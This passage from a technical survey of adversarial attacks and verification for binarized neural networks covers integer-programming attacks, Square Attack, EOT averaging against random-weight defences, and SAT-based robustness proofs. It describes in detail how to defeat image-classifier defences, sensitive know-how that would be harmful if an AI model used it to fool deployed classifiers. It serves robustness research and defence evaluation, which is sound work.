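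In the three-unit network, lowering the budget to 0.02 makes the limit misleading. The first unit's sum can fall only to 0.02, so the unit can't flip and there is no attack. But its constraint, $a\le 0.18\,h$, allows $h=0.11$ when the sum is 0.02. This fractional bit represents an output of −0.78, which brings the score to −0.78 and looks like a successful attack. The solver can rule this attack out only by trying both values of the bit. With hundreds of bits, it may have to try a very large number of combinations.

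*On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) reduces this problem by working forward from the first layer and fixing the bit of every unit that cannot flip within the budget. In the example, this sets the first unit's bit to 1 and immediately removes the false attack. Fixing bits in one layer also narrows the possible sums in the next. The method then solves small integer programs, each involving only one layer, to find pairs of units that restrict each other, such as two that can't both output +1. It also covers all nine wrong digits in a single program, which was three to seven times faster than solving nine separate ones.

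Kim and Luedtke tried this on nine MNIST networks with two to four hidden layers of 100 to 500 units. Of 445 test cases, the solver finished 376 within an hour without the additional constraints and 431 with them. The geometric mean solving time fell from 211.7 to 25.5 seconds, and the number of subproblems the solver examined fell from about 9,200 to about 7. These times aren't comparable with those of Khalil and colleagues, because Kim and Luedtke limited the total change over all pixels. The networks are also far smaller than the ones people use for colour photographs.

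### IProp, a search from the last layer backwards

To attack networks that are too large for the full program, Khalil and colleagues divide it into one small program per layer. Their algorithm, IProp (short for integer propagation), starts from the observation that the target's lead depends only on the last hidden layer:

$$a_{D+1,\text{target}}-a_{D+1,\text{prediction}}=\sum_j\big(w_{D+1,j,\text{target}}-w_{D+1,j,\text{prediction}}\big)\,h_{D,j},$$

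where $h_{D,j}$ now stands for the output itself, −1 or +1. If a unit has the same weight towards both classes, its output makes no difference to the lead. If the weights differ, the bracket is +2 or −2, and the ideal output has the same sign. The attacker can therefore read off an ideal output for every unit that matters, and IProp tries to get closer to this pattern in repeated rounds.

1. It runs the current image, at first the unaltered one, through the network and notes which units of the last hidden layer already have their ideal output.
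2. It adds a few randomly chosen units that don't, and makes the ideal outputs of both groups its target.
3. It solves a small integer program for the layer below, looking for a pattern of outputs that would produce as much of the target as possible. This pattern becomes the target for the next layer down, and so on to the first hidden layer.
4. It solves one more program for a change to the pixels, within the budget, that produces as much of the first layer's pattern as possible.
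5. It runs the changed image through the real network and keeps the change if the target class's lead has grown.

The rounds continue until time runs out or the search can't improve further. Each small program is NP-hard, like the full one, but it involves only one layer, and in practice the solver needed just a few seconds.

The budget applies only to the pixels, so the target for the last layer can easily be one that no permitted image could produce. IProp therefore starts by adding only 5% of the layer's units in each round, and halves this number after five rounds without progress. When several patterns serve the layer above equally well, IProp picks the one that changes the fewest units from their current outputs, since this pattern is more likely to be achievable.

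These precautions don't remove IProp's basic weakness. It fixes a target pattern for one layer before checking whether the layers below can produce it, so a failed round may mean only that the chosen pattern was impossible and another would have worked. As Kim and Luedtke point out, IProp can find attacks but can't verify that an image has none.

### Iterated FGSM against the best possible attack

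Khalil and colleagues compared the full program, IProp and an iterated version of FGSM on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. Their networks had either two hidden layers of 100 to 500 units or three to five hidden layers of 100 units. Accuracy on unaltered images was 90 to 95% on MNIST and 80 to 90% on Fashion-MNIST. They attacked 100 test images from each dataset with budgets such as 0.005 and 0.01, far below the 0.3 common on MNIST.

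On the small networks, FGSM changed the prediction for fewer images than the exact solver did. This is unusually good evidence that the attack is failing, because the solver finds the true optimum and the images FGSM missed have known adversarial examples. IProp came close to the optimum on these networks and beat FGSM on nearly all the other networks and budgets. FGSM improved little after the first 30 seconds, and IProp typically overtook it a few seconds later. The paper calls standard attacks "often [...] severely suboptimal" on BNNs, but it shows the size of the gap only in charts.

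Khalil and colleagues plotted the two class outputs of a small network, with three hidden layers of 30 units, as they varied a single input. They then replaced each sign function with the clipped linear function that the straight-through estimator differentiates, and plotted the outputs again. The two plots differ considerably in which class scores higher and by how much, so a gradient from the approximate network can point in the wrong direction for the real one.

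The plot covers one input of one small network, and it may exaggerate the problem for an attack that uses the substitute only for derivatives. Khalil and colleagues say their FGSM uses the gradient of the approximate network. If their code also used that network for the forward pass, which Athalye and colleagues found weakens attacks, some of the gap has nothing to do with BNNs.

The substitute gradient was still somewhat useful. IProp's success rate could rise considerably when the researchers first ran FGSM for five seconds and started IProp from the result instead of the unaltered image. FGSM evidently moved images in a helpful direction before it got stuck.

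### A better gradient attack overtakes IProp

Gupta and Ajanthan later compared IProp with their own attack, PGD on scaled logits, on a fully binarized MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 units. The scaled attack changed the prediction for more images than IProp did across the budgets they tried. It still relied on the straight-through estimator, so the substitute gradient was informative enough for the attack to outperform a search that Khalil and colleagues had designed specifically for BNNs. The gap that Khalil and colleagues found between IProp and FGSM is therefore better evidence about their version of FGSM than about gradient attacks in general.

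Large logits were not necessarily the problem all along, because the FGSM that Khalil and colleagues used directly increases the difference between two logits, and that difference doesn't saturate. Unlike that FGSM, the scaled attack starts from a random point and uses a loss that includes all ten classes. It also succeeds if the network predicts any wrong digit, whereas the published version of IProp targets one particular digit, so the scaled attack may have had an easier task.

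Gupta and Ajanthan didn't compute the exact optimum for their network, so we know which attack found more adversarial examples but not how many both missed. The solver can handle the network with two layers of 100 units in about half a minute per image, so running the scaled attack on that network would answer this.

### Random search and Square Attack

IProp doesn't scale to the deep convolutional networks used on CIFAR-10. Attackers can instead submit altered images to them and look at the outputs. However, several of these query attacks estimate a gradient from the outputs, which brings back the original difficulty. In a flat region, slightly altered images give identical outputs and the estimate is zero, which may be why ZOO failed so often against the fully binarized network of Bernhard and colleagues. *GenAttack* (2018), which describes a gradient-free attack, makes a similar point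 about defences that transform the input in a non-differentiable way.

Query attacks are a natural first test for networks trained without gradients. *Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks on 01 loss sign activation* (2024) trains networks with sign activations, some of them with binary weights, using a form of coordinate descent that needs no derivatives. The training code contains no straight-through estimator that an attack could use by default, but a white-box attacker could add one.

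*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not estimate gradients. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each brighter or darker by the full budget. It then picks a square at a random position and, in each colour channel, shifts the whole square to the upper or lower end of the budget. It keeps the change only if the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Squares work well on convolutional networks because these networks apply small square filters to the image, and a square patch completely covers more filter positions than any other shape of the same area.

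Random search of this kind can succeed when gradient masking makes PGD fail. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network trained with Logit Squeezing, a defence that other researchers had already broken with many restarts of PGD. A single run of PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 70.6% and 10,000 restarts reduced it to 5.0%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.6%. But this was a full-precision network, whose outputs respond to small changes in the input.

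Gupta and Ajanthan tried Square Attack on BNNs. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The scaled attack in the table is the Jacobian version.

| Network | PGD | Square Attack | Scaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision ResNet-18 | 0.00% | 0.55% | 0.00% |
| Weight-binarized ResNet-18 | 26.98% | 0.41% | 0.00% |
| Fully binarized ResNet-18 | 8.57% | 21.45% | 0.03% |
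| Full-precision VGG-16 | 0.04% | 2.25% | 0.00% |
| Weight-binarized VGG-16 | 47.32% | 1.98% | 0.00% |
| Fully binarized VGG-16 | 78.01% | 16.67% | 0.01% |

Binary weights alone gave no protection against Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. The attack did slightly better on the weight-binarized networks than on the full-precision ones, which confirms that PGD failed on the weight-binarized networks because of poor gradients.

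The failure of a gradient-free attack is no better proof of robustness than the failure of PGD. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left the fully binarized ResNet-18 with 21.45% accuracy and the full-precision one with 0.55%. But the scaled attack found adversarial examples for almost all the images that the BNN still classified correctly, so the BNN's true robust accuracy is at most 0.03%. The gap under Square Attack is therefore not evidence that binarization provides real robustness, even if gradient masking can't explain it.

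One likely reason is that Square Attack keeps a change only if the score improves. Consider only the first unit of the three-unit network, with each of its four pixels moved up or down by 0.03. Only one of the 16 combinations makes the sum negative. If three pixels are right and one is wrong, the sum is 0.04 and the output is still +1, the same as if all four were wrong. Partial progress therefore doesn't improve the score, and the search has to find the right combination by chance. If the unit output its sum instead, each correct pixel would lower the score, and the search could get them right one at a time.

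A real BNN gives an attacker somewhat more information, because its logits add up hundreds of units and can change in many small steps. This would explain why Square Attack still fooled the fully binarized networks on most images. The convergence analysis by Andriushchenko and colleagues assumes a smooth function, so it doesn't cover BNNs. An attacker could also accept changes that leave the score the same, which would let the search move across flat regions instead of returning to the same point each time.

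Square Attack may also be weaker than PGD for the same effort. In tests on adversarially trained ResNet-18s, the full-precision network had 54.05% accuracy under Square Attack and about 47% under the scaled attack, while a weight-binarized network had 46.67% and about 41%. Neither network has sign activations, so they can't be responsible for those gaps.

The table also shows that a common test for gradient masking, checking whether a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, can miss it. On the fully binarized VGG-16, Square Attack beat PGD by a wide margin, a clear warning of masking. On the fully binarized ResNet-18, PGD beat Square Attack, so the network would have passed the test even though PGD's figure of 8.57% was much too high.

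### Following the decision boundary

Boundary attacks start from a misclassified image and bring it closer to the original. They avoid flat scores in another way, by relying only on which side of the boundary an image is on. A BNN's output shows this as clearly as any other network's.

In the three-unit network, the attacker could start from the image (0, 1, 0, 0), which gives the first unit a sum of −1.3 and the network a score of −1. The prediction changes somewhere on the straight line between this image and the original, (0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1). The attacker can find that point by repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the change. Ten tests locate it to within about a thousandth of the line's length. It lies 7% of the way from the original image to the starting image, where the first pixel has changed by 0.043 and the second by 0.036. Both changes exceed the budget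 of 0.03, so the attacker still has to move along the boundary, changing the first two pixels less and the other two more, until no pixel has changed by much more than 0.025.

This last stage is the hard part in an image with thousands of pixels. The original Boundary Attack takes random steps. The Brendel-Bethge attack isn't gradient-free, because it uses the network's gradient to work out the direction of the boundary. But it needs the gradient only close to the boundary, where two classes have nearly equal logits and the softmax can't have saturated in favour of the true class.

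The Brendel-Bethge attack left 0.81% accuracy on Gupta and Ajanthan's fully binarized ResNet-18 and 0.10% on the VGG-16. These are the best attack results on either network apart from those of the scaled attack, and they support the same conclusion with a different method. But the Brendel-Bethge attack is slow and needs another attack to supply its starting image.

DeepFool, which works outwards from the original image, was much less consistent. It far outperformed plain PGD on the VGG-16 but did worse on the ResNet-18, where it left 18.92% accuracy compared with PGD's 8.57%. An experimenter who chose a single standard attack because it had worked on one of these networks could have badly misjudged the other's robustness.

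## Weights drawn at random on each run

Every attack so far relies on the network staying the same between steps. Galloway and colleagues got their best result against the Carlini-Wagner attack with a scaled BNN whose third convolutional layer drew new binary weights on each run. With 64 filters in its first layer, this network kept 71% accuracy after 100 iterations, compared with 1.8% for the best full-precision network. After 1,000 iterations it still had 38%, twice the plain BNN's accuracy.

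### How the random layer works

For each binary weight, the network stores a real number $w$, as every BNN does during training. On each forward pass it sets the binary weight to +1 with probability

$$p=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{w+1}{2},\,0,\,1\right)$$

and to −1 otherwise, where clip cuts the value off at 0 and 1. A stored weight of 0.4 becomes +1 on 70% of runs, a weight of 0 is a coin toss, and a weight of 1 or more always becomes +1. Courbariaux and colleagues had used such draws in training. Galloway and colleagues kept drawing at test time, as a defence.

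| Filters in the first layer | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on unaltered digits, random layer | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100 iterations, random layer | 71% | 57% | 46% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100 iterations, plain BNN | 7% | 12% | 22% |
| Transferred FGSM, random layer, adversarially trained | 56% | 68% | 78% |
| Transferred FGSM, scaled BNN without randomness, adversarially trained | 95% | 96% | 96% |

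Every row of the table except the first gives accuracy under attack. The protection is greatest in the network that makes the most errors on unaltered digits. With 64 filters, the network with the random layer misclassifies 8% of them, compared with 1.3% for the scaled BNN without randomness. As the network gets wider, both its error on unaltered digits and its accuracy under attack fall. Noise would explain both trends. A unit in a wider network adds up more random weights, and the random part of a sum of $n$ terms grows only with $\sqrt n$, while the rest can grow with $n$. The wider network therefore varies less from run to run, which would reduce its errors and make it easier to attack.

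Under transfer attacks, the order reverses and the narrowest network does worst. The attacker computes the adversarial examples on an ordinary substitute network whose gradient is not random, so the random weights can't disrupt the search. Adversarial training without randomness does far better at every width. Galloway and colleagues attribute this to a better decision boundary, which helps more than confusing the attacker with changing gradients.

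Like the plain BNN's figures in the table, the 71% is the rate at which the attack's search failed, because the attack had no perturbation budget. Some of these failures may have been near misses, since the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works and so tends to stop just across the decision boundary. The boundary moves when the network draws new weights, so an image that fooled the network with one set of weights may not fool it with the next.

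### One attack, many networks

Galloway and colleagues attribute the result to the attacker facing a different network, with its own gradient, at each of the attack's $n$ steps. They argue that a direction that lowers the probability of the true class at one step is unlikely to be the same at the next, so the attacker struggles to make progress. They compare this to attacking an ensemble of $n$ models, although the defender needs only one model and a random number generator.

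But all $n$ networks come from the same distribution, so their gradients have a common mean. Over many steps the noise mostly cancels out, while the mean keeps pushing the image in a similar direction. The network's own training converged in the same way even though its weights changed on every pass, but it took three to four times as many epochs as a BNN with fixed weights. The Carlini-Wagner attack does some averaging by default, because its optimizer, Adam, keeps a running average of past gradients. The drop from 71% to 38% between 100 and 1,000 iterations is consistent with noise slowing the attack.

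An attacker can speed this up by averaging before each step. Athalye and colleagues do so with a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If a defence applies a random transformation $t$ to the image before the classifier $f$ sees it, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb E_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\;\approx\;\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)),$$

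with $k$ fresh draws at every step. For a random layer, draws of the weights take the place of $t$. A white-box attacker knows the distribution but not the draw that the network will use on the finished image, so the image has to work on most draws.

If the gradient value from one draw of the weights has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average over $k$ draws has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt k$. Ten draws cut the noise to about a third and 100 draws to a tenth. PGD uses only the sign of each value. If the mean for some pixel is $0.3\sigma$ and the noise is normally distributed, one draw gives the right sign 62% of the time, ten draws 83% and thirty draws 95%. According to *Stochastic Security* (2020), published evaluations typically use 10 to 30 draws.

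Swapping the gradient and the average, as the formula does, requires a function without jumps, and a fully binarized network has jumps. Its exact gradient is zero on every draw, so the average is too. The attacker therefore has to average gradients from the straight-through estimator. This combination has worked against other defences. Athalye and colleagues used it on two random, non-differentiable image-cleaning defences and reduced accuracy to 0%. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used ten draws and the straight-through estimator against networks that label every pixel of a photograph, and found that random input transformations no longer made them more robust.

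### The average of the random layer

For Galloway and colleagues' layer, the attacker doesn't need to sample at all. The expected value of one binary weight is

$$\mathbb E[w^b]=p-(1-p)=2p-1=\operatorname{clip}(w,-1,1).$$

With $w=0.4$ this is $0.7-0.3=0.4$, the stored number. If $a_i$ are the layer's inputs, the expected weighted sum is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i w_i^b a_i\Big]=\sum_i \operatorname{clip}(w_i,-1,1)\,a_i .$$

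This is exact, because the inputs come from earlier layers that don't depend on the draw, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. So the average of the random layer is simply the real-valued layer from training, with any weight beyond ±1 cut back. A white-box attacker can put the stored weights in, switch the randomness off and get a gradient without noise from one pass per step. The defender can hardly keep these numbers off the device, since the device needs them for each new draw. (That also means the layer no longer takes up one bit per weight.)

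The calculation stops being exact at the next sign function. Take a unit with three inputs of +1, stored weights of 0.9, −0.4 and −0.4, and a threshold of 0. The expected sum is 0.1, so the averaged layer outputs +1. The real unit outputs +1 only if at least two of the three weights are drawn as +1, which happens on 48.9% of runs, so its mean output is about −0.02. Later layers then receive different values, so an attacker who uses the averaged layer in the forward pass is attacking a slightly different network. The attacker should therefore test the finished images on fresh draws of the real network.

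In a wide layer the randomness even does the attacker a favour. The sum of many independent random weights roughly follows a bell curve with mean $m$, the expected sum above, and variance $s^2=\sum_i\big(1-\operatorname{clip}(w_i,-1,1)^2\big)a_i^2$. With a threshold of 0, the unit's mean output is then approximately

$$2\,\Phi(m/s)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This rises gradually as $m$ passes zero, while a unit with fixed weights jumps. (Strictly it climbs in a great many tiny steps, because there are finitely many draws.) The slope of this curve is a bell-shaped substitute gradient whose width suits the unit, much like the one that Lun, Feng and colleagues fitted to spiking networks. The attacker still needs an ordinary straight-through estimator for any sign functions in the layers before.

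Galloway and colleagues did not test the 71% and 38% upper bounds with either method, and no published attack on their network appears to average over draws or use the stored weights.

*Exploring the Back Alleys* (2019) attacked several unusual kinds of network, including stochastic and binary ones. With white-box access, the simple iterative attack BIM worked on the stochastic networks, and more elaborate attacks worked less well. The elaborate attacks work better than BIM on ordinary networks, so noise, rather than robustness, probably weakened them here. The best black-box attack used a substitute network that was itself random.

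### What averaging did to other random defences

Among the defenses that researchers have attacked this way, the most similar is stochastic activation pruning, which randomly sets some activations to zero in each layer. Its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. After fixing a separate problem with exploding gradients, Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

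Athalye and colleagues also attacked a defence that randomly resizes and pads ImageNet photographs. Its designers had tested it with an attack optimized over a small fixed set of random patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed an attack on the full range as computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

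The measured robustness of any randomized network depends on how errors are counted across runs. Suppose a network misreads an altered image on 30% of runs. The ten-out-of-ten rule, which counts an attack as successful only if all ten runs fail, almost always scores this image as safe, but an attacker who can submit it five times has an 83% chance of causing at least one error. Averaging accuracy over draws gives 70% for this image, which is a fairer measure when the attacker has one try.

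Randomness can provide real robustness. *Stochastic Security* points out that the averaged classifier, $F(x)=\mathbb E[f(t(x))]$, is deterministic even though each run is random, and that a fair evaluation has to attack $F$. Averaging may move $F$'s decision boundary further from the data, which makes adversarial examples within the perturbation budget rarer, however many draws the attacker uses. Randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the input, has a proof of this kind of robustness for Euclidean distance. Alternatively, $F$ may be as easy to fool as before, and the noise may only mean that its gradient takes more computation to estimate. Athalye and colleagues don't consider a defence more robust just because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

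An experimenter can partly distinguish real robustness from hidden gradients by giving the attack more draws and steps and checking whether accuracy keeps falling. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), defences with random noise kept at most about 23.8% accuracy after one adaptive step, and 0% when steps were unlimited. Galloway and colleagues' network was still losing accuracy between 100 and 1,000 iterations, and they give no later figure.

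Slowing the attacker is more useful when the attacker has to pay for each query than when the attacker owns the device running the BNN and can query it almost for free. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested a defence that adds noise inside the network against black-box attackers who average five or ten outputs per update. Averaging weakened the defence even when the total number of queries stayed the same, which left the attacker far fewer updates, but the defence kept some advantage.

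*Adversarial Robustness Through Random Weight Sampling* later proposed random weights as a defence for full-precision networks. It trains the range of the random weights along with the network, and reports 16 to 17% more robust accuracy than a baseline under PGD and 22 to 25% more under the stronger Auto Attack. The larger gain under the stronger attack is a little suspicious, since random gradients would also produce it if the attacks don't average over the random weights. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes from its own case studies that randomness rarely helps a defence unless it is used in a principled way.

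### Switching precision at random

A related defence varies the number of bits instead of the weights. *Double-Win Quant* (2021) stores the numbers of an adversarially trained network at different precisions and reports that adversarial examples made for one precision often fail at another. The network therefore picks a precision at random for each input, and it is trained at random precisions to make these failures more common. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021) presents hardware for small devices that switches precision at random, also to combine robustness and efficiency.

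Bernhard and colleagues, who had seen the same poor transfer, attributed it to mismatched gradients and to rounding, which can cancel a small change at one precision but not at another. But *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023) reports that adversarial examples computed on networks with very few bits also fool networks with other bit widths and architectures. How well switching precision protects a network seems to depend on the precision at which the attacker computes the examples.

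Even if no attack transferred from one precision to another, random switching would not protect against an attacker who optimizes for all the precisions at once. In speech recognition, such an attack removed all of the protection. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) switch at random between one 32-bit and two 16-bit floating-point formats. They attacked one model at 32 bits until every altered recording produced the attacker's chosen sentence. In one of the 16-bit formats, 83% of these recordings no longer produced the exact sentence, but the word error rate measured against it was only 26%, so most of the attacker's words were still transcribed.

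When Pizarro and colleagues averaged the loss over all three formats, the attack succeeded on every recording. On their German models, it needed only slightly more noise, lowering the signal-to-noise ratio by about 1 to 2.4 decibels. Floating-point formats differ much less from one another than, say, 4-bit and 16-bit integers do, so an image classifier that switches between low bit widths may be harder to attack.

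Even if such a classifier withstood an averaged attack, it might not be robust, because averaging gradients can miss adversarial examples. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, prove this for networks that pick one of several linear classifiers at random. Suppose there are two inputs and two equally likely classifiers with weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Both give the image a score of 0.06, and a negative score is an error. An attacker who can change each input by at most 0.03 and follows the averaged gradient lowers both inputs by 0.03, which reduces each score to 0.03 and fools neither classifier. Lowering the first input and raising the second by the same amount reduces the first classifier's score to −0.03, so the network is wrong half the time.

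Sampling noise does not cause this failure, since the attack can still fail when the attacker averages the losses exactly, which *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) notes is possible with a handful of classifiers. The paper describes a stronger variant that averages the softmax probabilities instead.

Dbouk and Shanbhag replace the averaged step with an attack called ARC, which takes the classifiers one at a time, looks for a change that fools the current one, and keeps it if the average accuracy doesn't rise. On CIFAR-10, a random choice between two adversarially trained networks seemed about 15 points more robust than a single network under averaged PGD, but was less robust than the single network under ARC. A defence that switches between a few precisions also chooses at random from a short list, and if Bernhard and colleagues are right, the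 gradients at those precisions point in different directions. Averaging fails when gradients differ in this way, so an averaged attack could make random switching look more robust than it is.

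## How much robustness binarized networks have

Attacks give only upper bounds on a network's robust accuracy. A lower bound requires proving, image by image, that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's prediction. Fully binarized networks suit this kind of proof because their hidden units output only binary values, which logic solvers handle well.

### A unit as a counting constraint

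Take a unit with three inputs, each 0 or 1, and weights 1, −1 and 1. Suppose it outputs 1 when

$$x_1-x_2+x_3\ge 1 .$$

Write $\neg x_2$ ("not $x_2$") for the opposite of $x_2$, so that it is 1 when $x_2$ is 0 and 0 when $x_2$ is 1. Then $-x_2=\neg x_2-1$, and the condition becomes

$$x_1+\neg x_2+x_3\ge 2 .$$

The unit outputs 1 exactly when at least two of $x_1$, $\neg x_2$ and $x_3$ are true, so it can be computed by counting, without multiplication.

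The same substitution works for larger units, and every step is exact. A weight of 1 contributes the input itself, a weight of −1 contributes its opposite and raises the required number by one, and a weight of 0, which some networks allow, drops the input. Batch normalization changes only the required number, unless its learned scale is negative, in which case "at least" also becomes "at most". In the example, a threshold of 0.3 would be equivalent to a threshold of 1 because the sum is always a whole number.

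A satisfiability (SAT) solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which joins variables or their opposites with "or". Six clauses describe the example unit. If its output is 1, at least one statement in every pair of the three must be true, which gives three clauses. If its output is 0, no two can both be true, which gives three more. For a unit that needs 250 of its 500 inputs to be true, this method would produce more clauses than any computer could store. The usual remedy is a sequential counter, which adds variables that keep a running total. Its size grows with the number of inputs times the number that must be true, so this unit would still need roughly 125,000 extra variables and clauses. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) note that a network with only a few hundred units can easily produce a formula with millions of variables and clauses.

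Pixel values are not limited to 0 and 1, so Jia and Rinard round each one to a multiple of a fixed step size, 0.61 on MNIST and about 0.064 on CIFAR-10. Both step sizes are slightly more than twice the largest attack budget they test on that dataset (0.3 and 8/255). An attacker can therefore choose between at most two levels for each pixel value, which one true-or-false variable can represent.

Finally, the verifier adds another counting constraint for the attacker's goal, which is that some wrong class scores higher than the true one. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, they describe an adversarial image. If it shows that no such values exist, the network is robust on the original image at that budget.

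### Making the proofs fast enough

Narodytska and colleagues encoded BNNs for SAT solvers in this way in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017), using sequential counters. In 2020 they looked for architectures that solvers could handle more easily, with many weights set to zero. According to Jia and Rinard, the resulting MNIST network was fully connected, read black-and-white images and had about 20,000 non-zero weights. Solvers were still slower on BNNs than on full-precision networks, and too slow to measure a BNN's robustness meaningfully.

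Jia and Rinard changed both the solver and the training. A modern SAT solver tries values for variables and works out what follows. When the values lead to a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination responsible. Their solver, MiniSatCS, works out what follows from a counting constraint directly, without translating it into clauses. If the example unit must output 1 and $x_1$ is 0, the other two statements must both be true, so $x_2$ is 0 and $x_3$ is 1. If $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0, the output is 1 whatever $x_3$ is. To make these inferences, the solver only has to keep a count for each constraint. Handling the constraints directly made the average proof between 1.35 and about 5,100 times faster, depending on the network and the solver used for comparison.

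The training changes made an even larger difference. The first change spreads the zero weights evenly across the layers. In a small MNIST network trained with the older method, 81% of all weights were zero, but only 16% of the weights in the first layer were, and the solver took 756 seconds per image on average. With a similar overall share of zeros but at least 83% in every layer, the solver took 0.002 seconds.

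Jia and Rinard also penalized large constraint bounds during training. A solver checking "at most 3 of these 100 are true" can stop as soon as it finds a fourth, but it can't settle "at most 50" until much later. On a larger MNIST network, the penalty cut the average bound from 148 to 2.7 and the average solving time from about 40 minutes to 0.005 seconds.

These changes reduce accuracy. The penalty lowered the larger network's accuracy on unaltered images from 98.88% to 96.26% on MNIST and from 53.91% to 35.17% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks with complete proofs are poor classifiers, partly because their designers made them easy to verify.

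### Verified accuracy with and without adversarial training

Jia and Rinard verified a small network with two convolutional layers and a larger one with four. On CIFAR-10, the small network has roughly 6,200 hidden units and the larger one has roughly 62,500, counting the units at every position in the image.

They first trained some of these networks without adversarial examples, which shows how much robustness binarization provides by itself. The small CIFAR-10 network classified 55% of unaltered test images correctly. At a budget of only 2/255, the solver finished on all 40 randomly sampled images and found that the network was not robust on any of them.

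On MNIST, at a budget of 0.1, the small network was robust on 52% of the sample. The version with unevenly spread zeros was just as accurate on unaltered digits but robust on at most 15%. Both networks are fully binarized, so binarization alone can't explain the higher figure. Some of the 52% probably comes from pixel rounding, because an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can affect only pixels within 0.1 of a rounding threshold.

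The next table shows results for the adversarially trained networks. The first number in each pair is accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, and the second is verified accuracy. The low, middle and high budgets are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on MNIST, and 2/255, 5/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Training budget | No attack | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 0.1 | 97.44% | 93.47% / 89.29% | 86.22% / 66.49% | 70.68% / 25.45% |
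| MNIST, larger | 0.1 | 97.46% | 95.47% / 91.68% | 92.56% / 75.35% | 86.98% / 40.14% |
| MNIST, small | 0.3 | 94.31% | 91.74% / 90.24% | 87.43% / 82.14% | 80.70% / 66.42% |
| MNIST, larger | 0.3 | 96.36% | 94.82% / 93.71% | 92.19% / 88.55% | 87.90% / 77.59% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 2/255 | 46.58% | 33.70% / 26.13% | 18.85% / 8.26% | 9.32% / 2.39% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 2/255 | 47.35% | 38.22% / 30.49% | 28.20% / 13.30% | 19.60% / 4.98% |
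| CIFAR-10, small | 8/255 | 37.75% | 33.88% / 32.18% | 29.02% / 24.82% | 24.60% / 18.93% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 8/255 | 35.00% | 32.45% / 31.20% | 29.17% / 26.39% | 26.41% / 22.55% |

The solver ran out of time on at most 0.01% of images in any of these tests, so the verified figures are practically the true robust accuracy. Some BNNs are therefore robust, such as the larger MNIST network, which resists every possible change of up to 0.3 on 77.59% of the test images. The rounding helps the defender here too, because a completely black pixel stays at the lowest level under any permitted change, and most of an MNIST image is black.

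PGD overestimated robustness in every test, sometimes badly. On the larger MNIST network trained at 0.1 and tested at 0.3, accuracy was 86.98% under PGD, but the true figure was 40.14%, so PGD missed adversarial examples for almost half of the test images. The attack took 100 steps and used a substitute gradient that Jia and Rinard had tuned to strengthen the attack, so most published attacks on BNNs are probably no better.

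PGD can also rank networks in the wrong order. Under PGD with a budget of 0.1, the MNIST networks trained at 0.1 appear more robust than those trained at 0.3, but the proofs show the opposite for both network sizes. The same reversal occurs with the larger CIFAR-10 network at 2/255.

### What the clipped gradient did to adversarial training

Adversarial training depends on the attack, because the network learns only from the adversarial examples that PGD finds. Jia and Rinard first used the clipped straight-through estimator, then replaced it with a smooth rule,

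$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial q}\,\big(1-\tanh^2(\alpha z)\big),$$

where $z$ is a unit's weighted sum, $q$ is its output and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the gradient fades as $z$ moves away from zero. For a unit with $z=2$, the clipped estimator passes nothing. The smooth rule passes about 7% of the gradient with $\alpha=1$ and about 31% with $\alpha=0.6$, but almost nothing with $\alpha=3$.

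In the version they call adaptive gradient cancelling, Jia and Rinard chose a new $\alpha$ at the start of each training epoch. They tried values between 0.6 and 3.0 on a sample of training images and kept the one that made PGD succeed most often. For the last ten epochs, they also ran the exact solver on images where PGD had failed and trained on the adversarial examples it found. The table gives the results for the larger CIFAR-10 network at 8/255.

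| Gradient rule in training and attack | No attack | PGD accuracy | Verified accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped estimator | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% | 11.66 points |
| Smooth, $\alpha=1$ | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% | 10.28 points |
| Adaptive $\alpha$ | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% | 4.61 points |
| Adaptive $\alpha$ and solver examples | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% | 3.86 points |

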